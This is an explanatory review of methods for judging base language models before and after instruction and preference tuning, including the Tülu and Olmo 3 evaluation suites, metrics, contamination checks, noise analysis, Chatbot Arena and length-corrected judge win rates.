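# Evaluating base language models as starting points for instruction and preference tuning

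## Base models, tuning, and what it means to be a good starting point

A base language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as base models, which their developers then train further on example instructions and on judgements about which answers people prefer. This later training, known as post-training, teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Anyone building an assistant has to choose a base model to start from. The candidates may be models released by other organisations, models from in-house experiments, or checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model at different points in its training.

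Choosing the wrong base model is costly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the costs of developing a 32-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI. The work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, with roughly 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. The team ran each stage of post-training several times because the best settings have to be found again for each base model. Repeating all this for every candidate would take far more compute, so developers look for less compute-intensive ways to judge which candidate is worth the effort.

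### How a base model learns, and why it does not answer

Pre-training starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* puts the usual amount of text at 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens. To generate text, software draws the next token using the trained model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

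This procedure does not specifically teach a model to answer questions. On a web page, the text after a question may be an answer, another question, an advertisement or a list of related topics, and a base model gives each of these some probability. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". InstructGPT, the tuned version, replied: "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

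Larger and newer base models behave the same way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts two models with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes this with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute tuned from that same base model, names Bush in a full sentence and stops. Both outputs contain the right answer, but tuning changed the form of the response.

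The habit also distorts test scores. Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, observed that base models often start writing another question instead of finishing an answer, which makes it hard for grading software to find the answer. On CMath, a Chinese primary-school mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 18% when given a plain instruction. The researchers then put a few solved problems before each new one and cut the output off wherever the model began another problem. With the same weights, the 8B model scored 53% and the 70B model scored 76%, reversing their ranking.

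### What each stage of post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the next token, as in pre-training, but on prompts paired with good answers. According to Lambert, this stage teaches format and lays the basis for following instructions.

Preference tuning works from comparisons between answers. In the recipe that OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes, people ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to earn higher predicted rewards. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y⁺* and a rejected answer *y⁻*, it minimises

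−log σ( β [ log π(*y⁺*|*x*)/π₀(*y⁺*|*x*) − log π(*y⁻*|*x*)/π₀(*y⁻*|*x*) ] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the procedure keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The quantity falls as the model moves probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, relative to the frozen copy. Lambert associates preference tuning mainly with style and preferences that are hard to quantify, along with a smaller gain in ability.

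Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the result. The model samples several answers, the checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. An answer the model never samples earns no reward, so theorists study coverage, the probability a model gives to good answers, including ones it rarely produces.

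Developers combine the stages in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues used one base model to make Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. They trained both with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and trained another variant, RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone.

Differences between base models should survive tuning if it mostly brings out what they learned in pre-training, but a weaker base model can catch up if tuning teaches it a good deal. In 2022 OpenAI described tuning as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. That argument is weaker now that tuning can use a larger share of compute. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and got a better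 model. The extension alone took about 12% as much GPU time as the initial pre-training.

### Present score, potential and product

Someone who calls a base model good may mean that it scores well now, that it would score well after a given tuning, or that the product built on it is good. Often only some of these are true of a model.

Direct evaluation tests a model as it is. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, consider it useful for judging deployment-ready performance. For someone about to tune the model, the resulting score is at best a clue to how it will perform afterward. Among the six Llama models that Luan and colleagues tested on mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B scored highest of the tuned versions but did poorly among the base versions.

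Post-training potential is how well a base model would perform after a specified kind of post-training. Zhang and colleagues measure something close to it by fine-tuning every model the same way, on data specific to each benchmark, before testing it. This fine-tuning is narrower than the tuning used to make an assistant, and a model could respond well to one and badly to the other.

A product's quality depends on both its base model and everything its developer did afterwards. Lambert reports that the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 through new post-training alone. Two products can therefore differ by 13 points even when their base models are identical. Post-training can also hide a very large difference between base models. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.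 Sometimes judging a base model by its product has no practical use, because the developer keeps the base model private. Ettinger and colleagues note that this is the case for Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open competitors to their own model.

### Potential as a ranking problem

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, where they propose a rubric-based probe called RuDE, state the problem formally. Take a set of base models θ₁, …, θₙ and a target task *T*. Let PostTrain(θ, *T*) be the model that results from applying a post-training algorithm to θ for that task, and let *S*_gen be the score of the resulting model on open-ended questions. The aim is to find a scoring function *S*(θ, *T*), computable on the base model alone, such that for any two candidates

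*S*(θᵢ, *T*) > *S*(θⱼ, *T*) ⟹ *S*_gen(PostTrain(θᵢ, *T*)) > *S*_gen(PostTrain(θⱼ, *T*))

A probe is any measurement of the untuned model proposed as *S*. It only has to rank base models in the order of their tuned scores, not predict those scores. Potential is defined for a particular task and tuning algorithm, so a base model has no single potential. The same model may be the best candidate for reinforcement learning on mathematics and a mediocre one for general chat.

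The definition does not specify whether each base model gets the same recipe or the recipe that suits it best. Using the same recipe isolates the base model's contribution, but the settings may happen to fit one candidate better than another. Tuning the recipe for each candidate is closer to what a developer would do in practice, but takes more work. A developer who controls the whole process can also choose the earlier training stages. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) frames the goal as choosing pre-training, midtraining and post-training together to maximise the task score after the last stage, an objective that does not include the base model's own score.

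The condition is also too strict to meet exactly. Two tuning runs from the same base model can end with slightly different scores, so no probe could always correctly rank base models of nearly equal quality. Researchers instead ask how closely a probe meets the condition.

### The measures

Several common probes start from the probability that a model gives to a text. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

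exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Different models split text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexities hard to compare. Suppose that two models each give the answer "Paris" a probability of 1/32. The perplexity is 32 for a model that treats the word as one token, but the square root of 32, about 5.7, for a model that splits it into two, even though both gave the word the same probability.

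Bits per byte removes this difference. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability, divided by the number of bytes in the text. "Paris" takes five bytes and a probability of 1/32 corresponds to five bits, so both models get 1 bit per byte. Ettinger and colleagues apply the measure to the correct answers of test questions when they compare small experimental models. These models often score no better than chance on the test itself, but the probability they give to the correct answer already shows whether they are improving.

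Pass@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success is 5% with one attempt and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, with fifty. A model can therefore score very low at *k* = 1 and still produce occasional correct answers that reinforcement learning can build on.

Other measures describe how well a probe agrees with the tuned scores. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the same order, so guessing gives 0.5.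 Without ties, Kendall's tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) use pairwise accuracy in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* to compare 50 models, which make 1,225 pairs.

Four invented base models show how these numbers behave.

| Base model | Score before tuning | Rank | Score after tuning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
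| Alder | 62 | 1 | 76 | 3 |
| Birch | 58 | 2 | 84 | 1 |
| Cedar | 55 | 3 | 80 | 2 |
| Elm | 41 | 4 | 48 | 4 |

The differences in rank are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so Spearman's rho is 1 − (6 × 6)/(4 × 15) = 0.4. Tuning reverses two of the six pairs, Alder–Birch and Alder–Cedar, so pairwise accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67, and Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The Pearson correlation is 0.89, but a developer who took that as a sign of an excellent probe and chose Alder would end up 8 points below Birch.

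The correlation is high because of Elm, which is far behind the other models both before and after tuning. Without Elm, the Pearson correlation falls to −0.57 and pairwise accuracy to one in three. A strong correlation across models of very different quality may therefore be of little use to someone choosing among models of similar quality, which is the usual situation.

### Why "base" is no longer a clean category

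The idea that a base model is trained only to continue web text fits GPT-3 better than it fits most recent models. Many developers now finish a base model with midtraining, a stage that uses smaller and more carefully selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that most frontier models have such a phase. The term is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description, and lists preparation for post-training among the stage's purposes. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining as a bridging stage that strengthens chosen abilities, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, while preserving general ones.

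Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes material that a later stage would once have introduced. Of its 100 billion tokens, about 6% are instruction data and 8% are thinking traces, mostly step-by-step reasoning generated by other models. The instruction data include some 1.4 million examples from the collection behind Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ettinger and colleagues removed the chat format's special markers from the instruction data and joined the messages with blank lines. They also ran SFT on models trained with candidate mixes and tested the results, so they chose their base model partly for its performance after tuning.

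This makes untuned scores harder to compare. One base model may do well on a question-and-answer test because it has more knowledge, and another because it was already trained on the format. The second may have less left to gain from SFT. Developers also differ in what they exclude from training. At a conference held by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker from the company Arcee AI said the recipe for a model called MAI-Thinking-1 excluded synthetic data and the output of other language models, and even filtered such text out of web pages. "Base" now refers to a stage in a developer's process, before the tuning meant to make an assistant, and two models at that stage may have been trained quite differently.

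Evidence about which base model to choose comes from several kinds of work. Test suites provide scores after tuning. Some experiments apply the same tuning to many base models, while others vary the pre-training and hold the tuning fixed. Theory and reinforcement-learning experiments address which models have room to improve. Correlation studies compare probe results with scores after tuning, and developers' reports describe how they chose a base model.

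## How the test suites are built

Developers compare language models with test suites. A suite is a set of benchmarks plus rules for prompting the models and combining the scores. Each benchmark is a collection of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its suites in unusual detail, including the code. It built them first for Tülu, a series of post-training recipes, and later for OLMo, a series of models it trains from scratch.

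### From Tülu to Olmo 3

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) built the first of these suites in *How Far Can Camels Go?* because developers were advertising open models as equal to ChatGPT based on limited evidence, often a few tasks graded by another model. They wanted both tests with definite answers and open-ended requests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard has 23 reasoning tasks. TyDiQA covers 11 languages, and HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions. For open-ended requests, they used AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. They used ToxiGen to test for toxic text and TruthfulQA to test for common falsehoods. Eighteen annotators also judged answers to 332 instructions.

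Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, divided their suite into development tests and held-out tests. They used the development tests to choose training data and settings, and did not look at scores on the held-out tests until they had finished. The held-out tests covered every skill except safety.

| Skill | Tülu (2023) | Tülu 3 (2024), development | Tülu 3 (2024), held out | Olmo 3 Think (2025) |
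|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA | MMLU, PopQA, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Hard, DROP | AGIEval English | BIG-Bench Hard, ZebraLogic, AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | GSM8K, MATH | DeepMind Mathematics | MATH, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OMEGA |
| Code | HumanEval | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench | HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench v3 |
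| Instructions and chat | AlpacaEval | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF | IFEval, IFBench, AlpacaEval 2 |
| Other languages | TyDiQA | none | none | none |
| Safety | ToxiGen, TruthfulQA | XSTest, HarmBench, Do-Anything-Now, JailbreakTrigger, WildJailbreakTest, WildGuardTest | none | the six from Tülu 3, plus BBQ, StrongReject, ToxiGen, WMDP |

The mathematics tests became much harder as models improved, and the list for Olmo 3 Think no longer includes GSM8K. The six safety tests from 2024 mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two also check that it answers harmless ones. Ettinger and colleagues kept all six for use during training and added four more. They also moved GPQA and AGIEval, which had been held out for Tülu 3, into the main list.

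IFEval tests whether a model obeys constraints that a program can check. It has only 25 kinds of constraint, so developers can easily train for them. Lambert and colleagues therefore wrote IFEval-OOD, which has 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or naming a certain number of people. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on the new test. Part of that gap may exist because the new constraints are harder, but another experiment suggests that training for IFEval's constraints also contributed. When they left out synthetic training data aimed at particular skills, including instruction following, the IFEval score after SFT fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, while the IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 17.6% to 18.0%. Someone who tuned several base models on this data and ranked them by IFEval would partly be measuring how well each had learned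 IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint.

### Prompts and settings that change scores

A tuned model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Lambert and colleagues used one for every test except DROP, a reading-comprehension test. They put 15 solved examples before each question in PopQA, eight in GSM8K, four in MATH and three in BIG-Bench Hard. For several tests they formatted the examples as earlier turns of a conversation. For MMLU they gave no examples and asked the model to summarise its reasoning before answering.

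The wording of a prompt can change which model scores highest. On DeepMind Mathematics, the same team tested two prompts, one with solved examples in a style borrowed from base-model testing and one that explained the task and asked for reasoning. With the solved examples, a Tülu 2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.7% and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 21.2%. With the explanation, Qwen rose to 54.7% and the Tülu 2 model fell to 13.6%. Other tests are less sensitive to the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, switching from five examples to none changed each of the nine models' scores by at most 3.2 points.

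The choice of prompt can determine whether tuning seems to help. Wang and colleagues tested LLaMA 65B on GSM8K before and after tuning it on their full data mixture. Tuning lowered the score from 14% to 10% when the examples in the prompt contained only answers, but raised it from 50% to 59% when they included reasoning.

Next, the grading software has to find the answer in the output. Models often didn't follow the answer format that Lambert and colleagues showed them on MATH, so the team searched for answers in three formats instead of one, which raised some scores by up to 10 points. Short written answers are also hard to grade because the list of accepted answers is rarely complete. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, Ettinger and colleagues report 74.1 for Olmo 3 32B and 12.4 for Gemma 3 27B, both base models. They also made multiple-choice versions of CoQA and four similar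 tests, using another language model to write the wrong options. On the multiple-choice CoQA, the two models scored 96.4 and 95.8. Multiple choice is easier, which narrows any gap, but Olmo's lead fell from about 62 points to less than one, so the original lead probably had little to do with understanding the passage.

Sampling temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable token. A low temperature suits a single attempt, while a higher one makes repeated attempts more varied and so more useful. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 for pass@1 on HumanEval and 0.8 for pass@10. For the Olmo 3 base models, Ettinger and colleagues tried a range of settings on five models and chose 0.6 because it gave good scores for both single and repeated attempts. They also used 0.6 after post-training because they had found that models that write out their reasoning degenerate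 quickly at low temperatures.

The last choice, how to average the scores, can change which model ranks first. Wang and colleagues give two averages for their 65-billion-parameter models. On the first, which uses one setting per benchmark, Tülu scores 56.7 and a model tuned only on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared online, scores 56.3. On the second, which also counts alternative settings such as GSM8K without reasoning, the ShareGPT model leads by 48.1 to 47.0. Including safety tests can matter even more. In the results that Lambert and colleagues report for very large models, DeepSeek V3 leads Llama 3.1 405B Instruct by 79.0 to 78.1 without the safety tests but trails it by 75.9 to 79.0 with them.

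### Test questions in the training data

A score can also be misleading if the model saw the test questions in training, which is called contamination. Lambert and colleagues removed training data that overlapped with their tests, but could not rule out that the closed models they compared against had trained on those tests. The same doubt applies to any base model whose developer keeps the training data private.

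For Olmo 3, the institute wrote a program called decon to search training text for test items. It splits each item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage. When a short run of tokens in a training document matches a test question, the program extends the match in both directions until too many tokens differ. It then calculates how much of the question it has found, giving more weight to rare phrases. For items without a passage, the question normally counts for 75% of the final score and the answer for 25%, and the answer must appear near the question. Short texts need a closer match because they are more likely to match by chance.

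Contamination does not always raise scores. While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that all of GSM8K had leaked into some of their training data, but the model trained on the cleaned data did better on GSM8K. They cite an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model: the leaked questions were in a different format from the one used in testing. A developer who knows that a rival base model saw a test in training therefore cannot correct its score by subtracting a few points.

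### OlmoBaseEval, a suite for base models

The suites described so far are for tuned models. In November 2025 the institute released OlmoBaseEval with Olmo 3, having built it to guide decisions during pre-training and midtraining. To save compute when comparing training data, the Olmo 3 team used models of up to one billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens. Even when models this small score above chance, the differences between their scores may be noise.

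Ettinger and colleagues expanded the suite from 11 tasks to 43, adding mathematics, code, science and medicine. They then grouped the tests using 23,000 scores from 70 open models, treating two tests as similar if the models ranked in a similar order on both. They used Ward's method, which starts with every test in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variance within groups. The researchers chose by hand where to stop merging, and moved some tests so that each group had one format. Model rankings differed considerably between tests with short written answers and tests answered with the letter of an option.

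The team next tested models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to find the size at which a model's scores become informative. Small models made no visible progress on many of the ordinary tests, so the researchers made two suites. The Easy suite measures the bits per byte of correct answers, which improves steadily even in models with 190 million parameters. The Main suite uses ordinary scores, and the researchers use it to guide midtraining and the final pre-training run.

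| Part of OlmoBaseEval | Tests |
|---|---|
| Easy: mathematics and code | MATH, HumanEval, MBPP, MBPP translated into 17 programming languages |
| Easy: questions and language | ARC, MMLU, CSQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, SocialIQA, PiQA, CoQA, DROP, Jeopardy, NaturalQs, SQuAD, SciQ, QASPER, Basic Skills, DBQA, ProtocolQA, Lambada, MedMCQA, MedQA, SciRIFF |
| Main: mathematics | GSM8K, GSM Symbolic, MATH, MATH 500 |
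| Main: code | HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench, DS-1000, DeepSeek LeetCode, and HumanEval and MBPP in six other programming languages |
| Main: filling gaps in code | three versions of HumanEval |
| Main: multiple choice, science | ARC, MMLU (STEM), MedMCQA, MedQA, SciQ |
| Main: multiple choice, other | the rest of MMLU, CSQA, PiQA, SocialIQA, Basic Skills, and multiple-choice versions of DROP, Jeopardy, NaturalQs, SQuAD and CoQA |
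| Main: short answers and language | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Lambada, Basic Skills, DROP, Jeopardy, NaturalQs, SQuAD, CoQA |
| Held out | MMLU-Pro, LBPP (code), DeepMind Mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard |

The researchers checked that models which did better on the Easy suite also tended to do better on the Main suite. This supports using the Easy suite to predict other base-model scores, but it doesn't show how well either suite predicts performance after tuning. With post-training in mind, the team recorded pass@16 on several mathematics and code tests, because they had observed that it was roughly the upper limit on what reinforcement learning could add.

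The suite also includes masked perplexity, a measurement on chat data. Ordinary perplexity on chat data partly reflects whether a model knows the style of an assistant, which it can pick up quickly in tuning. To remove this effect, the researchers take a small base model and a version of it briefly fine-tuned on chat. For each token *y* after the text *x*, they calculate

log *p*(*y*|*x*) in the fine-tuned model − log *p*(*y*|*x*) in the base model

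The conversations come from WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, and UltraChat, which language models generated. The researchers leave out the user's messages and any tokens that became much easier to predict after a little fine-tuning, using a threshold they set by inspection. They then compute perplexity on the remaining tokens, which are harder to learn.

During midtraining, the team also ran a version of the post-training tests on base models. A plain "Question:" and "Answer:" layout replaced the chat template, and the software cut off any text after the answer. To save money, the team left out AlpacaEval and another test that needs a paid judge model. When these results disagreed with the Main suite, the cause usually seemed to be noise, so the team relied mostly on the Main suite.

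### Separating signal from noise

To decide which tests were reliable enough to keep, the Olmo 3 team used a method from Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*. The method compares how far apart a test places different models with how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

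noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last *n* checkpoints of one model

Suppose several models' scores on a test range from 40% to 60%, with a mean of 50%. The signal is 20/50, or 0.4. If one model's score averages 50% over its last checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point, the noise is 1/50, or 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

Fluctuation between checkpoints is a convenient measure of noise because it requires no extra training runs. To see whether it reflects other kinds of randomness, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Tests that were noisy between checkpoints were generally also noisy between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

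They then tested whether the ratio identifies tests that are useful for decisions. For 25 pre-training datasets, they compared the ranking of small models with that of one-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. They measured decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that the two rankings put in the same order. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

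For OlmoBaseEval, Ettinger and colleagues measured signal across ten outside base models trained with about 4 × 10²³ operations, and noise across the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B. They dropped BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between favouring one answer and the other. They replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets when these were available. For midtraining they repeated the analysis with checkpoints from five preliminary runs. They kept CruxEval, which asks a model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, but left it out of the code average because it was so noisy. They also drew more answers per problem on some code tests.

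Changing the metric can help more than dropping tests. When Heineman and colleagues replaced exact-match scores on MATH with bits per byte, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6. Decision accuracy when using 150-million-parameter models to predict one-billion-parameter models rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%. But because their definition uses the same metric at both sizes, this shows only that bits per byte in a small model predict bits per byte in a larger one, not that they predict the larger model's accuracy. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints helped less, raising decision accuracy for the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

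A test can work better with fewer questions. Decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher with only the 16 MMLU subjects that had the highest signal-to-noise ratios than with all 57. Flawed questions may be part of the reason. Earlier work had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and half of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

### Sampling error and choosing questions

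Even if a model's answers never varied, its score would depend on which questions happened to be in the test. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is approximately

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.25/164), or 3.9 percentage points. A two-point lead over another model is about three problems. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 5.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the lead would run from about −9 to +13. In practice, both models answer the same problems and tend to fail on the same hard ones, which makes the comparison more precise. If their results differ on a fifth of the problems, the interval runs from about −5 to +9, so the lead is still very weak evidence that one model is better.

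For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error is 1.4 points on all 1,319 GSM8K questions, 3.5 points on the random 200 that Wang and colleagues used to save time, and 9.1 points on a 30-question AIME exam. Ettinger and colleagues average several attempts at each AIME question, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the error from having only 30 questions. Sampling error also makes some apparent effects of training hard to interpret. The BigCodeBench score of Tülu 3 8B fell from 11.5% after SFT to 7.4% at the end of post-training, but on a test of 148 problems that is only six fewer correct answers.

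Another way to gain precision is to choose questions that suit the model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

σ( *a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ) )

where θᵢ is the model's ability and *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. The parameter *a*ⱼ, called discrimination, describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The method estimates difficulty and discrimination from the right and wrong answers of many earlier models. It then picks questions to suit each new model and reports the ability that best fits the model's answers, in place of the percentage correct.

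A question gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of getting it right. In this theory the amount is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the question's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of success. A question with a 95% chance of success gives about a fifth as much information as an equally discriminating one with a 50% chance. Evaluators can give an early checkpoint easier questions than a finished model and still score both on the same scale.

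The method assumes that, for a model of a given ability, success on one question is independent of success on another. This is doubtful when several questions are about the same passage. Tuning may also make some questions much easier simply because the model has learned to answer in the expected format, in which case difficulty estimates from tuned models would be wrong for base models.

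## How chat quality is measured after tuning

Most benchmarks in these suites have known answers. Chat is harder to score because a request for a cover letter, for example, has many acceptable answers. Evaluators can have people or a judge model compare two answers, write a program that checks for certain features, or grade each answer against a list of criteria.

### Votes from people

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, types a request and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and the site reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected 240,000 votes and that they agreed well with the judgements of expert raters.

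A plain share of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site uses a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a rating *R* and assumes that A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

The software picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to beat it 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. The method has since spread to code completion and questions about scientific literature, and *DSArena* (2026) extends it to full data-science reports.

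Voters' standards rise over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.1% of the time, and within a given pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes by the same person. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, so voters still ranked the models the same way even as their idea of an acceptable answer changed. When the researchers estimated the drift from other unchanged models and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without such an adjustment, a developer cannot compare acceptance rates collected a year apart.

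Developers can also game an arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many private variants and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Ratings contain random error, so the highest of many is usually too high. If 27 equally good variants each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points above the true one on average.

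Votes and prompts from the site are also useful for training. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They recommended that the site publish every score and limit private variants. That would prevent selective reporting, but developers could still train on the prompts.

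### Win rates from a judge model

Collecting votes takes too long for a developer who wants to test many checkpoints. AlpacaEval uses a judge model instead. For each of its 805 prompts, the judge gives a probability *p*ᵢ that the tested model's answer is better than that of a fixed baseline model. The score is the average of these probabilities:

win rate = 100 × (1/805) Σ *p*ᵢ

A model equal to the baseline scores 50%. In AlpacaEval 2, which the Olmo 3 team still used in late 2025, the baseline and the judge are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

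Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard to test models on harder requests. They sorted 200,000 Arena prompts into 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, each prompt had, and drew 500 prompts from high-scoring topics. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt before rating the two models' answers on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. A Bradley–Terry model turns the ratings into a win rate against an early version of GPT-4.

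Across 20 models, the Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.92 for a length-corrected AlpacaEval. MT-Bench, an older test with 160 prompts, reached 0.90 but gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 23% of model pairs, compared with 87% for Arena-Hard. The correlations are probably high partly because the models ranged widely, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard's correlation fell to 0.71 when Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

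### Length, and a correction for it

Judge models tend to prefer longer answers. When Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA 13B on a range of datasets for the first Tülu, win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the models' answers. This alone does not prove a bias, since longer and more varied answers may also be more helpful. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) provides clearer evidence by asking the same models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible.

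To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

probability of preferring the tested model = σ( θ + φ tanh(*d*/*s*) + ψγ )

Here θ is the tested model's advantage over the baseline, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The function tanh levels off, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty. Setting *d* to zero for every prompt gives the corrected win rate.

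Suppose θ is −0.2, φ is 1 and the last term is zero. The model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half the prompts and 800 characters longer on the other half. The standard deviation of the differences is 400, so *d*/*s* is either 0 or 2, and its tanh is 0 or 0.96. The judge prefers the model with probability σ(−0.2), or 45%, in the first half and σ(0.76), or 68%, in the second. The raw win rate is therefore 57%, but the corrected rate is 45%, which puts the model behind the baseline.

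The correction had similar effects on real models:

| Win rate (%) | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
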